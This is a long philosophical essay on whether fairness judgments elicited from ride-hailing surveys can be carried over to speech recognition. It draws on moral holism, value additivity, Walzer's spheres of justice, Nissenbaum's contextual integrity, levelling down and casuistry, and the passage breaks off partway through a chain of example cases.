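*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) discusses a simple example of the problem, inspired by Kant. It is better that a person is happy if she is virtuous, but unhappy if she is vicious. No single weight for happiness in a sum can fit both judgments, because the first requires a positive weight and the second a negative one. A researcher who interviewed people only about the virtuous would get a clear positive weight and confidently misapply it to the vicious.

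Brown thinks that philosophers can avoid this problem by dividing the cases into parts differently. If the parts are combinations such as "virtuous or happy", then nearly any set of verdicts on complete cases can be written as a sum. He concludes that additivity is much less important in such disputes than people suppose. But this approach makes prediction harder, because it needs as many basic parts as there are complete cases. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 complete cases, and so 1,024 values to find. Someone who knows 1,023 of the verdicts still can't work out the last one. A model like this can represent any moral view, but it lacks the small set of weights, constant from one case to the next, that made transfer possible.

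The scoring formula that researchers fit to pairwise choices is additive, so these limits apply to it. Keeling works out some of them in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*. No weighted sum can represent a situation in which a person should act if exactly one of two factors is present, but not if both or neither is. His example is a bomb with one switch in London and another in Chicago, which goes off only if the switches point in opposite directions. A person should panic if one villain gets past the guards to a switch, but not if both do. Defenders of the additive model can answer that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, not that a villain got past the guards, and that a weighted sum can include this reason.

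Keeling's main argument concerns thresholds. If two factors each have a weight of 1, and each scores 1 when present and −1 when absent, the sum is 2 when both are present, 0 when only one is, and −2 when neither is. If the rule is to act when the sum is at least 0, one factor is enough. If the sum must be more than 0, both are needed. The additive model in Keeling's form allows only one of these thresholds, so it can't represent both kinds of case, although both exist. A statistician can fit a separate threshold for each application, but then the weights alone are not enough to transfer a judgment. For example, people might give the same weights in two applications to a large gap between groups and a failure to warn users about it, yet call a system unacceptable in one application if it has either fault and in the other only if it has both. A company that carried over the weights would still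 not know whether one fault is enough to make its system unacceptable.

Frances Kamm generalized Kagan's objection into the principle of contextual interaction. She writes, "A property can behave differently in one context than in another". She means that the property's own influence can change, not only that other factors may outweigh it. Killing might therefore be worse than letting die in one setting and no worse in another, even when everything else in each comparison is equal.

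Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, replies that this is too easy to say. Both of Rachels's cases take place in bathrooms, but nobody thinks the conclusion holds only in bathrooms. Any pair of examples shares many features that could have been different. Someone who suspects that one of those features limits the result has to explain why it would make a difference, which Norcross thinks is much harder than suspecting that it does.

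Norcross's demand is fair, and it gives the speech company some protection, because a critic can't block the transfer merely by observing that fares and words are different. But a critic has some explanations to offer, such as consent. People who have agreed to something lose some of their grounds for complaint, which is why a boxer can't object to a punch that would be an assault in the street. If passengers agreed to their fares and speakers agreed to nothing, the critic has done what Norcross asks. The company also has more at risk than a philosopher, who can wait for an opponent to explain the difference. If the company guesses wrong, it may choose a recogniser that serves Black speakers worse than they would have accepted.

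### A condition that never varies

Passengers normally see a fare and an expected wait before they confirm a ride. Suppose that this was so for every ride in a survey. The model predicts a choice between two options from the difference in their scores:

s(A) − s(B) = w₁(x₁(A) − x₁(B)) + … + wₙ(xₙ(A) − xₙ(B))

In the earlier scoring formula, let the last feature, xₙ, be whether the passenger agreed to the terms, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Passengers agreed under both options, so the last bracket is 1 − 1 = 0, and the term disappears whatever wₙ is. A weight of 50 therefore fits people's choices exactly as well as a weight of zero, and more answers about such rides would not help. Researchers usually set the software to prefer small weights unless larger ones fit the data better. With that setting, it returns zero, which looks exactly like a finding that agreement doesn't matter, even though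 the survey had no evidence about agreement.

Asking people to rate one ride at a time leads to a similar mistake. The effect of agreement becomes part of the constant that the model adds to every ride's rating. If the company applies the model to speech recognition, where that agreement is absent, the constant is still added, and systems may look more acceptable than respondents would find them.

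Agreement may also work as an attenuator in Dancy's sense, by changing how much the gap between groups counts. The badness formula from the earlier example of the two dispatch systems and two recognisers can include this:

badness = average burden + (b + c × (1 − agreed)) × gap

Here "agreed" is 1 if the people affected accepted the terms beforehand and 0 if they didn't, b is the weight of the gap when they did, and c is the extra weight when they didn't. For rides, c is always multiplied by zero, so the survey can measure b but not c.

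Suppose that b and c are both 0.25. The company learns from rides that the gap has a weight of 0.25 and applies that weight to the two recognisers, which makes the less equal one, X′, look better. But nobody shows speakers their expected error rate and asks them to accept it, so by the respondents' own standard the weight should have been 0.5, and at that weight Y′ is better. This error could occur even if respondents agreed with each other perfectly and the model predicted all their choices about rides, so testing the model on more rides, as researchers usually would, would not reveal it.

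The numbers are invented, and people may turn out to care little about agreement in either application. Answers about ordinary rides can't show whether they do, but researchers can vary the condition. For example, they can describe a ride whose fare the passenger learns only on arrival, and see whether people mind an unequal fare more in that case. Imaginary cases are easy to make up, so a careful survey of one domain can cover conditions that never occur in it.

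Two difficulties remain. First, researchers only think to vary a condition if they suspect it matters, and they tend not to notice conditions that always hold, just as few people would list gravity among the conditions of a safe building. Second, some features of the new application are hard to add to the old one. For example, to test how much it matters that speech is tied to people's identity, a researcher could invent a taxi app that charges passengers according to their accent, but the researcher would then be asking about speech again.

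### Defences of general principles

Some philosophers think that holism is compatible with moral principles, and so perhaps with transfer. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept that reasons vary with context but deny that this counts against principles, because the variation may itself follow rules. For example, on one reading of Kant, the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favour only when the happiness is compatible with the moral law. This is a definite principle, even though whether happiness counts as a reason depends on the context. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, also argues that holism leaves room for such rules.

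Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what moral properties are. If goodness were simply the property of being a pleasure without malice, pleasure would be good in some cases and not in others, but the pattern would not be accidental.

People with good moral judgment can judge new situations reliably. McKeever and Ridge also argue that this would be impossible unless only a limited number of features could serve as reasons, and a limited number of enablers and disablers affected those reasons in regular ways. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, has objected that people gain knowledge in other fields without relying on principles. Other critics compare moral judgment to a skill that works in a wide range of situations but can fail in ones unlike any the person has met.

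Selim Berker raises another objection to particularism. Many particularists hold that no finite rule leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. Berker argues that, without such a rule, it is unclear what it means for something to "count in favour". If he is right, a particularist who denies that there is such a rule can't even state the holism that was supposed to cause the problem. A trained model is a finite rule, so anyone who hopes to build a good one has a stake in whether Berker is right.

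Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, they show at most that a principle exists and that its exceptions follow a regular pattern. The company needs to know what the principle is, including the exceptions that never arise with rides. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout the history of the subject, and that no proposal has won wide agreement. If a principle does lie behind people's judgments, the company would have to find it by asking about many applications, as different from one another as possible. This would cost far more than asking about speech recognition alone.

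Default reasons offer a more modest defence. Even Dancy allows that some features count for or against an action by default. Pain, for example, is bad unless something makes it otherwise, so only the exceptions need explaining. Mark Lance and Margaret Little similarly hold that a statement such as "lying is wrong" is true under normal conditions but can fail outside them, for instance in a game where deception is part of the fun.

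This seems to me… 

a fair place to start, an engineer at the speech company might say, and the engineer would have a point. If unequal burdens are bad by default, the company may presume that unequal transcripts are bad too, and whoever disagrees has to say why. But the presumption gives only a direction. It doesn't say how many extra errors overall are worth accepting to narrow the gap, which is what the company has to decide. It also holds only under normal conditions, and the normal conditions of a ride, with a fare on the screen and a button to accept it, are not those of a recorded job interview.

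The remaining defence is to include the conditions in the reason. On this view, the reason to return a book is that somebody borrowed it from a person who had the right to lend it, not just that somebody borrowed it. That reason is absent when the lender is a thief. Several philosophers, among them Crisp and Joseph Raz, have proposed such "whole" reasons, which never switch from counting for an act to counting against it because they already include everything that could change them.

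A reason that includes all the relevant facts counts the same way wherever it occurs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worry that a reason made of so many facts will seldom occur twice. This makes it nearly impossible to transfer judgments from one domain to another. For example, the whole reason against unequal waits in ride-hailing might be that some passengers wait longer than others for a service they pay for, on terms they have seen, with a bus as the alternative. That combination of facts never occurs in speech recognition.

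Crisp's reply to Dancy suggests looking for shorter reasons instead of longer ones. He says that Dancy's examples all concern reasons that depend on something more basic. Borrowing, for example, matters because of ownership or trust, and perhaps these more basic reasons are constant. A reason such as "it harms people who can't avoid it" could apply to both ride-hailing and speech recognition. However, respondents in a ride-hailing survey judge minutes and dollars. To apply the basic reason to speech recognition, the company has to know how much harm a misheard word does, which the survey doesn't measure.

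### How finely to describe a case

Whether unequal speech recognition shares the relevant features of unequal ride-hailing depends on how detailed the description is. Both cases fit the description "software gives one group a worse result than another", but so does a ferry app that gives islanders longer journeys than people on the mainland, which hardly anyone would call unfair. A description this broad leaves out too much to determine whether a case is unfair.

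If the description specifies that the group is disadvantaged and can't easily avoid the worse result, it excludes most ferry passengers but still fits both original cases. If it specifies that the group's members never accepted the result, it fits the speakers but not the riders, who confirmed their fares. With enough detail about miles, drivers and census tracts, it fits only the Chicago fares. Adding detail makes it safer to say that all cases fitting the description deserve the same verdict, but fewer new cases fit.

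Somewhere in between there should be a description that includes everything relevant and nothing else. Brown assumes one in his formal work by grouping together all possible situations that differ only in ways that don't affect their value, and treating each group as a single case. This is legitimate in a proof about additivity, but a company that could draw up those groups for speech recognition would already know what matters morally in that domain, and would have little need of the ride-hailing survey. Casuists, who reason from settled cases to new ones, try to find the right level of detail by comparing cases. Political philosophers who think each kind of good has its own standard of fair distribution would include the kind of good in every description.

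So a company can't establish by logic that the two cases are alike, but it can still have evidence that they are. If people judge rides, loans and hospital beds by the same few features, those features are more likely to matter for transcripts too. A survey about only one application doesn't provide this kind of evidence.

### Teaching moral values first

Nathaniel Sharadin, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies holism to the training of AI systems. Developers who want a system to respond to human values usually start with moral ones, such as avoiding harm and telling the truth, and treat others, such as humour and prudence, as an afterthought. In *Morality first?* (2024), Sharadin argues that there is little reason to start with moral values and that doing so may distort what the system learns.

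Sharadin thinks that values strengthen, weaken and silence each other, as well as outweigh each other. A joke may be funnier because it is at the expense of a thoroughly nasty person, and the same joke may be less funny when it is about someone everybody loves. If values only outweighed each other, developers could teach a system each kind separately and then teach it how to weigh them. If Sharadin is right, a system that has learned about cruelty without learning about humour would misjudge both. He claims only that many philosophers take this view seriously and that, if it is true, systems trained on one kind of value first will at best improve up to a limit.

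Sharadin discusses moving from moral values to other values, but the same difficulty arises in moving between two applications. A higher fare can draw drivers to a neighbourhood that needs them, so people who tolerate unequal fares may do so because of this benefit. Mishearing a speaker has no comparable benefit. A weight taken from judgments about fares could therefore include an allowance for economic usefulness that does not belong in a judgment about transcripts, and nobody could detect that allowance from the weight alone.

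Sharadin considers the alternative of teaching all kinds of value at once. He admits that this would be much harder, since developers already struggle to collect enough examples of moral values alone, but he suggests that they might make progress by combining a few kinds that often interact, such as morality and prudence. Even if a system recognised every value in a situation, somebody would still have to decide how to weigh them against each other, such as how much hurt to accept for the sake of humour. He wants developers either to make these choices openly or to leave them to users.

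Defenders of the usual order can reply that it seldom means learning morality in isolation. Developers train a large language model on moral examples only after it has learned from an enormous body of text about jokes, money, illness and everything else people write about. That text already contains many interactions between values. Sharadin's objection is more damaging to a narrow classifier trained only on moral labels, or to a few weights fitted to a survey about rides.

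A system that learns about one domain first can also learn about others later. Children learn that lying is wrong before they learn about exceptions such as surprise parties and poker, and most of them learn to handle the exceptions. Sharadin himself compares training an AI system to raising a child. If moral reasons have default directions, a system could learn the defaults first and the exceptions later, as long as its training includes such exceptions. A model trained first on ride-hailing would need corrections from people who had read the speech recognition transcripts.

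## Features of a domain that change the judgment

A company that asks people about speech recognition, to correct what it learned from ride-hailing, still has to decide which uses of speech recognition the new answers apply to. The same recogniser may transcribe someone's text messages, a trial, and recorded interviews that an employer uses to screen job applicants. These uses form a single domain, covered by one set of answers, if domains are defined by technology, but three domains if they are defined by purpose. Defining domains by institution would divide the uses differently again, since one hospital might use the recogniser both for doctors' notes and for interviewing nurses.

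A ride-hailing app that takes spoken orders is hard to assign to one domain because a single mistake can cause harms from both. If the app mishears an address and sends the car to the wrong street, the passenger suffers a speech recognition error and a longer wait.

### Technology, purpose or institution

The same ambiguity arises in privacy policy. In 2012 the White House proposed that companies use personal data only in ways that fit the context in which people gave it. Helen Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, found that people in the debate meant four different things by "context": a technology, a company's business model, an industry, or a social domain such as education, health care or family life.

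Nissenbaum argues that context should mean the social domain, not the business model, the industry or the technology. If the business model sets the context, a company can change what respect for context requires by changing its business. If the industry sets it, respecting context means following rules that the industry wrote for itself. Technology is a poor guide because people do the same things through different media. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis's critique of her work, quotes her example of a bank, whose customers can reasonably expect the same rules about their information online, on the phone and at the counter.

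A social domain, in Nissenbaum's sense, has its own activities, roles, aims and norms. By that standard the recogniser works in three domains, and the voice-operated app belongs to transport, because the spoken order is only a means of getting a ride, as a phone call to a taxi office used to be. Classing the app as transport is useful because the company can measure how much later the car arrives after a misheard address. For this one product, it can therefore express recognition errors as minutes of delay and apply judgments about waiting to part of the harm. Those judgments don't cover whatever is wrong with an app that understands some people's voices and not others'.

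### Walzer's spheres of justice

Nissenbaum's view draws on *Spheres of Justice* (1983), by the political philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer argued that the meaning a society gives a good determines who should get it, so no single principle covers everything of value. *Walzer and Justice* (Reiner 2025) repeats his example of bread, which can be food, the body of Christ or a means of hospitality. The right way to distribute it may depend on which it is. Walzer thinks that in the modern United States, medical care should go to the sick, public office to people with the relevant talents, and yachts to whoever can afford them.

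Walzer accepts inequality within a sphere. He objects when people gain an advantage in one sphere merely because they have one in another, as when a rich person buys votes. One of his examples is George Pullman, the maker of railway carriages, who built a town around his factory and tried to run his employees' lives as he ran his machines.

For Walzer, then, it may be fair for the price of a ride to rise with demand, because a ride is something people buy. But testimony is part of a trial, and a court that gave wealthier witnesses better transcripts would let money decide something it shouldn't. Job screening raises a similar worry, because a recogniser that mishears the accent somebody learned at home can affect whether they get a job, even though accent is irrelevant to most jobs. In *Science Facing Interoperability as a Necessary Condition of Success and Evil*, Demichelis (2022) thinks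 that machine learning makes such spillovers likely, because it looks for correlations in data from every part of life. He quotes a director of a Chinese credit-scoring programme who said that someone who plays video games for ten hours a day would count as idle, though it isn't clear that any real score used this information.

Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, applies Walzer's idea to the choice between mathematical measures of fairness. Many people think it wrong to make voters pass a test, even if everyone has an equal opportunity to take it, because they want everyone to end up with an equal vote. They see nothing wrong with tests for jobs, where they want a fair competition. Binns suggests that a measure of equal opportunity may suit software that selects people for interviews. For airport security, he suggests that checking every group at the same rate may be better,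 even if the groups differ in risk, because singling one out damages social solidarity.

This gives the recogniser different tests for different uses. A court transcript resembles a vote, so the court might require equal accuracy for everyone. An employer might require only that equally qualified applicants from each group have the same chance of reaching the next round. A recogniser that makes five more errors per hundred words for one group would fail the court's test but could pass the employer's if the errors never changed who reached the next round. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that each fairness measure suits a limited range of uses, and offers a flowchart based on twelve criteria for choosing one.

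In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) builds on Walzer to argue that privacy requires information to move in ways that suit the setting. The relevant norms depend on who sends and receives the information, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and on what terms it moves. For example, a mortgage applicant may sign a form that lets a credit bureau send the bank a report. If the bureau sent the same report to the applicant's landlord, it would break the norm.

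When a new flow of information breaks an old norm, Nissenbaum would compare the two by their effects on the people involved, by general values such as fairness, and by the purposes of the domain, rather than condemn every such flow. If loose access to medical records keeps people from seeing a doctor, it defeats the purpose of health care. A ride-hailing survey about wait times would not cover any of these considerations. Two speech recognisers with identical error rates may deserve different moral judgments if one company deletes the recordings and the other sells them.

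### Disputes about what a good means

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, reviewed Walzer's book in The New York Review of Books in April 1983 and thought its central argument failed. People argue about justice, he pointed out, because they disagree about how to distribute things. The United States paid for some medical care for the old and the poor, which Walzer took as evidence that Americans regard medicine as a need. But it also let the rich buy much better care, and Dworkin thought this was also evidence of what medicine means to Americans. If justice means following shared understandings, there can be no just answer where people don't share one.

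Dworkin also doubted that goods stay in separate spheres. Wealth influenced American politics mainly by buying television time, an issue that involves elections, property and free speech at once. He suspected Walzer of assuming a fixed set of spheres, each with rules that a society must accept completely or not at all. But a country might owe the poor some medical care without owing them everything the rich can buy. Similarly, if a city subsidised ride-hailing for disabled residents, a ride would be partly a purchase and partly a public service, and classifying it as transport wouldn't be enough to set the fare. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, similarly complained that Walzer gives no clear method for resolving conflicts.

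His most basic objection was that a society's conventions may themselves be unjust. Justice, he wrote, is "our critic not our mirror".

In his reply in The New York Review of Books that July, Walzer denied that he assumed fixed spheres. He said we have to discover them by studying a particular society, and that some goods may turn out to have mixed principles. He also thought most disputes take place within a shared tradition. For example, people who disagree about affirmative action mostly accept that jobs have something to do with talent. Such disputes call for interpretation, which he compared to the work of Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, who decides hard cases by finding the principles behind existing law. Critics can use those principles against a society's actual practices.

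Dworkin answered that the record on medicine fits several interpretations. Perhaps Americans leave medicine to the market but make inconsistent exceptions, treat it as a need but often fail to provide it, or deliberately combine the two approaches. When several interpretations fit, Hercules picks the one closest to what justice requires in the abstract. Walzer therefore couldn't adopt Hercules's method without giving up his view that justice depends on conventions.

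Reiner defends Walzer's argument about medicine by saying that it depends on how much modern Americans care about long and healthy lives, not on whether they agree about insurance. Hardly anyone disputes that they care a great deal. People who want to leave medicine to the market would have to show that this concern isn't widespread or that it is compatible with selling care. This makes Walzer harder to refute, but the second option seems open to them, since someone can value a long life highly and believe markets are the best way to provide it.

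Nissenbaum's theory has the same difficulty. Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, notes that Nissenbaum's followers compare a person using Google to a researcher in a public library. Google might instead describe the person as a customer, or as a product it sells to advertisers. Diamantis expects that courts would tend to accept the description given by the richer and more persistent side. An employer could likewise say the speech recogniser only takes notes at interviews, while a rejected applicant says it helped make the decision.

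Dworkin is right that naming the domain doesn't settle what is fair in it. But he agreed with Walzer that distributing goods justly requires knowing what they mean to the people concerned. Much of this knowledge is about particular features of a case, which people can often establish without agreeing on which sphere the case belongs to. For example, they don't have to classify the voice-operated app to check whether a passenger can type the address instead.

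### One person's gain, another's loss

A driver can't collect passengers in the suburbs and the city centre at the same time, so when drivers are scarce, a dispatch system can usually shorten waits in one place only by lengthening them elsewhere. Fares are a little more flexible, because the company could pay for cheaper rides out of its profits. If it cuts the driver's share instead, fewer drivers may come.

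Correct transcripts are not scarce in this way, because software can transcribe one speaker accurately without taking accuracy away from another. Developers do face some limits, since recording more Black speakers costs money and a small model might get worse at one accent as it gets better at another. But developers can often relax these limits, which depend on budgets and design.

A judgment about using a speech recogniser for dictation might not transfer to using the same recogniser for job screening. Someone dictating a letter has no reason to care how well the recogniser works for a stranger. But when an employer has one vacancy, a candidate whose interview is garbled may lose the job to one whose interview is transcribed accurately. The difference in accuracy then does harm that the same number of errors, spread evenly across candidates, might not do. In this respect the job is like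 a driver in ride-hailing when drivers are scarce.

### Levelling down

Scarcity also affects an important objection to closing gaps. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to levelling down, or making groups more equal by making the better-off group worse off, when the loss helps no one else.

Their main example is an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can first tell it to label more of the uncertain Black patients "high risk". This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point there are too many false alarms, and a gap may still remain. The developers can then close it by relabelling some white patients "low risk". The program now misses equally many cancers in both groups, but only because more white patients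 go untreated, and no Black patient benefits.

Developers seldom intend to make results worse for the better-off group. It happens because most fairness measures require two numbers to be equal without specifying what they should be. A program that finds every cancer satisfies such a measure, and so does one that finds none. Developers usually pick the most accurate program among those whose results are equal enough across groups. Changing the program's least certain predictions makes the groups equal with the least loss of accuracy, and both groups have such predictions. So results improve for the worse-off group and worsen for the better-off group until they meet somewhere in between.

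Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the method improved results for the disadvantaged group and worsened them for the other. Developers can easily overlook the loss because reports usually give only the difference between groups. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for computer vision lowered the average rate of correct detections in every group.

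The badness formula from the earlier example has the same flaw for some weights. Badness was the average burden plus b times the gap. Let w be the error rate of the worse-served group and v that of the better-served group, with equally many people in each. The average is then (w + v)/2 and the gap is w − v, so

badness = (½ + b) × w + (½ − b) × v

If b is one half, the second term is zero and the badness is the error rate of the worse-served group. If b is above one half, v has a negative weight, and adding errors to the better-served group's transcripts lowers the badness. The next table shows this for the two recognisers from the earlier example and two new ones. Z′ gives everyone the error rate that the worse-served group had under X′. W′ improves the worse-served group's transcripts and leaves the others unchanged.

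| Recogniser | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Badness if b = 0.5 | Badness if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X′ | 14 | 6 | 14 | 14.8 |
| Y′ | 13 | 11 | 13 | 13.2 |
| Z′ (levelled down) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| W′ (levelled up) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8.2 |

At b = 0.6, Z′ scores better than X′, although it helps nobody and more than doubles the errors of one group.

A ride-hailing survey could easily produce such a weight. Suppose that in every pair of dispatch systems, the more equal one shortened waits in the suburbs and lengthened them in the centre. Respondents who always want to help the worse-off group, however much this harms the other, will choose the more equal system every time. Weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 5 all predict these choices. For the speech company, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 determines whether the formula recommends spoiling white speakers' transcripts. Researchers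 could distinguish these weights by adding a pair in which the company closes the gap by leaving cars idle in the centre, without shortening waits in the suburbs. Many people who accept longer waits in the centre when the suburbs benefit would probably reject them when nobody does.

The objection to levelling down has less force where drivers are scarce. A passenger in the centre waits longer because the driver has gone to someone in the suburbs. One can still think the exchange unfair or the loss too great, but someone benefits from it. With speech recognition, adding errors to one person's transcript doesn't remove any from another's, so the objection applies fully. If the company can build W′, there is no reason to consider Z′. There is also less excuse for X′, since the company can't defend the gap by pointing to people who would lose if it narrowed, as a ride-hailing company sometimes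 can with unequal waits.

Job screening is an exception. Making the clearest transcripts worse would improve the relative chances of candidates whose interviews come out garbled, so the complaint that nobody gains would be false. Making them worse would still be a bad policy, because the employer would know less about every candidate and could hire a person to check the transcripts instead.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard that the system must meet for every group. A rule that no group may have an error rate above 10 per cent would exclude X′, Y′ and Z′ and allow W′. Their proposal prevents developers from satisfying a fairness requirement merely by adding errors, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

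### Losing money and losing recognition

A ride-hailing company can refund a passenger it overcharged. It is less clear what would make up for being misheard every day by speech recognition software. Binns distinguishes between harms in how a decision distributes benefits and harms in how a system represents a group. For instance, a state with several official languages may have a duty to treat them equally even if nobody can point to a speaker who lost anything. Choi and Choi consider unequal speech recognition partly a harm of this second kind.

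However, the two applications don't divide neatly between harms of distribution and harms of recognition. When drivers in Boston cancelled on passengers with African-American names, those passengers lost time and also had reason to feel insulted. A person whose dictation software mistypes a shopping list may lose only a few seconds. Philosophers also disagree about whether the two kinds of harm are distinct. In a debate Binns cites, one side holds that justice has two irreducible parts, recognition and distribution, and the other holds that disputes over money always come down to how much a society values certain people or traits. If the second side is right, objections to the Chicago fares are already about social standing, and they may apply to speech recognition better than they seem to.

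Even where respect is not at issue, people may measure equality differently in the two domains. Egalitarians disagree about whether to equalise people's welfare, their resources or what they are able to do. A fare is easy to describe as a resource, whereas a working voice interface matters mostly for what it lets people do. Binns notes that work on fair machine learning usually assumes that everyone values an outcome equally, which is often false. Someone who can't use a keyboard may be unable to write at all if a recogniser fails.

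### Buyers, workers and citizens

What a company owes people depends on its relationship with them. A passenger is a buyer, who can reasonably expect an honest price and the advertised service. The driver is doing a job, and may object to a dispatch rule that every passenger likes if it means long unpaid trips across the city. Passengers' answers about fair waits therefore don't even cover everyone in ride-hailing.

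The person harmed by a speech recogniser's mistake is often not the customer. Someone who buys dictation software can complain to the seller or stop paying. In a trial, the court buys the software, but errors in the transcript affect the witness. The witness has a claim against the court to a fair hearing, which doesn't depend on what anyone paid. A job applicant has some claim on an employer to be judged on ability. Neither claim closely resembles a ride-hailing passenger's complaint about price.

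Dworkin would warn against deriving too much from these labels. A voice-operated app run by a city could serve the same person as a customer and as a citizen, and people might disagree about which role should set the fare. Still, respondents can't consider the role if the survey doesn't mention it. For example, the statement "A recogniser makes twice as many errors for Black speakers" omits who bought the recogniser and what the speakers were entitled to expect from that buyer.

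### Choosing and leaving

Binns discusses luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are acceptable if they result from people's free choices and informed risks, but not if they result from bad luck. Speakers don't choose the accent they grow up with, so luck egalitarians would object to speech recognition errors caused by it. Where people live is partly a choice, so somebody who moves to a distant suburb for a bigger garden has a weaker complaint about waiting for a ride than somebody who can't afford to live anywhere else.

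People sometimes have a legitimate complaint about a disadvantage that results from their own choice. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected that luck egalitarianism would leave people without support if they gave up paid work to care for a dependant. Binns extends the point to people who stay in a high-crime neighbourhood because they want to improve it. If they pay more for rides, their choice to live there is a poor justification for the higher price. A ride-hailing model that includes only the neighbourhood can't distinguish them from other residents.

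Being able to leave limits how much harm a company can do to a customer. If most people pay $10 for a ride and one group pays $14, the difference is $4. But if a taxi makes the same trip just as quickly for $12, a passenger who knows this loses at most $2. The limit disappears when there is no taxi or the passenger doesn't know about it. In speech recognition, people who dictate letters can type them or buy another program, but a job applicant can refuse a recorded interview only by giving up the chance at the job, and a witness under a court order can't refuse at all. Someone who accepts a gap in fares because passengers have alternatives may therefore not accept a gap in the accuracy of court transcripts.

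### Seriousness and repair

In the cancer example, the developers accept extra false alarms because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. A measure that counts each as one mistake would hide that difference, and word error rate has the same defect. If a witness says "I did not sign it" and the recogniser drops "not", the error reverses the testimony. If another witness says "um I did sign it" and the recogniser drops "um", the error does no damage. Both count as one error in five words, a word error rate of 20 per cent.

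Some minutes of waiting matter much more than others, for instance on the way to a hospital, but they are still more alike than transcription errors, which can be harmless or can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A weight for the average burden therefore has a fairly steady meaning for rides, while for speech it depends on which words the recogniser gets wrong. Before using such a weight for speech, the company would need to know whether the errors in each group's transcripts were mostly harmless.

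Somebody has to notice a mistake before anyone can repair it. A person dictating a message sees the wrong word on the screen and corrects it. A court can check a disputed sentence against the recording, if it kept the recording. A rejected applicant usually doesn't see the transcript, so the error stands. A ride-hailing platform can easily refund an overcharge once someone discovers it, because the fare is on record. But a passenger who sees only one fare doesn't know what people elsewhere paid, so discovering the overcharge may take a study of millions of trips.

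### Knowing who belongs to the group

Ride-hailing companies may not know their passengers' race. Pandey and Caliskan had to compare neighbourhoods instead, and a company could also correct its fares by neighbourhood. Lower fares in mostly Black neighbourhoods would also benefit white residents and would miss Black passengers who live elsewhere. People who approve of equal treatment for neighbourhoods do not necessarily approve of treating passengers differently by race, even if both policies would narrow the same gap.

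A voice contains more direct evidence of a speaker's group. Software may be able to guess a speaker's dialect from a few sentences and switch to a model that suits it. This would let the company help the worse-served speakers without adding errors for others. Without any information about groups, the company can't target the improvement, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that enforcing equality may then raise or lower performance for everyone.

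But the guess about dialect is also new information about the speaker, and in Nissenbaum's terms, whether using it is acceptable depends on where it goes. Using it to transcribe the sentence serves the purpose for which the person spoke, but passing it to an employer with the transcript does not, and would give the employer a new way to discriminate. The voice-operated ride-hailing app could use the same guess to transcribe an address more accurately, then pass the guess to the software that sets the fare. People who had approved of dialect detection for accurate transcripts would have given no opinion on its use in setting fares, even though the app, the voice and the passenger were the same.

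## Moving a judgment by comparing cases

An app that takes spoken ride orders belongs partly to ride-hailing and partly to speech recognition. Cases like this may let us carry a judgment from one domain to the other without a formula. We can start with a case on which nearly everyone agrees, then change one circumstance at a time, checking after each change whether they still agree.

Philosophers call this casuistry. It peaked in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, then fell into disrepute, partly because critics such as Blaise Pascal thought it could excuse anything. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin argued for reviving it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) and hoped that doctors would use it. Tallmon quotes their definition in *Casuistry* (2001). Casuists compare a new case with paradigms, which are cases people have already settled, and arrive at rules that are "general but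 not universal or invariable" and hold with certainty only in typical conditions.

*The Return of Casuistry* (Keenan, 1996) gives the example of maritime insurance. For centuries, people read a papal ruling of 1237 as a ban on it. By the early 1500s, European merchants were trading with Asia and the Americas and could no longer work under the ban, so they asked scholars at the University of Paris for a new answer. The scholars compared the insurer, who guarantees the merchant the value of the cargo, with a ship's captain, who undertakes to bring the cargo itself to port. Everyone already accepted what the captain did, and the scholars found the two cases alike, so they concluded that insurance could be legitimate too.

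They could instead have defined usury and checked whether insurance fitted the definition. Someone who applies a principle this way keeps it fixed and accepts whatever verdict follows.

In reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the American philosopher John Rawls, a person can revise both her principles and her verdicts about particular cases until they fit together. Suppose she believes that no neighbourhood should pay more per mile than another, but sees nothing wrong with a higher fare across a toll bridge. She revises the principle to allow for costs the driver bears. The new principle may then conflict with another of her verdicts, perhaps that night fares are unfair, and this time she may give up the verdict.

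A casuist keeps the verdict about the starting case and may have no principle, only maxims, or rules of thumb, picked up while working through cases. In practice people mix these methods. Keenan reports that Jonsen later called principles and circumstances complementary, and that James Childress, a leading defender of principles in medical ethics, came to accept that people revise principles in light of cases.

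### From a fare to a dictation program

Take a district where a ride costs more per mile than elsewhere because drivers avoid the place. Suppose that nearly everyone who hears of it calls it unfair, and that their reason is that residents get a worse deal on a ride through no fault of their own. (The verdicts in this chain are guesses, not survey results.)

If the fares were equal but residents waited twelve minutes for a car while others waited six, the burden would be time instead of money, and the original reason would still apply. The company could no longer argue that the burden attracts drivers, as it could with the higher fare. But it could argue that while drivers are scarce, it can shorten these waits only by lengthening others. Most people would probably still call the waits unfair, but be less sure what the company should do about them.

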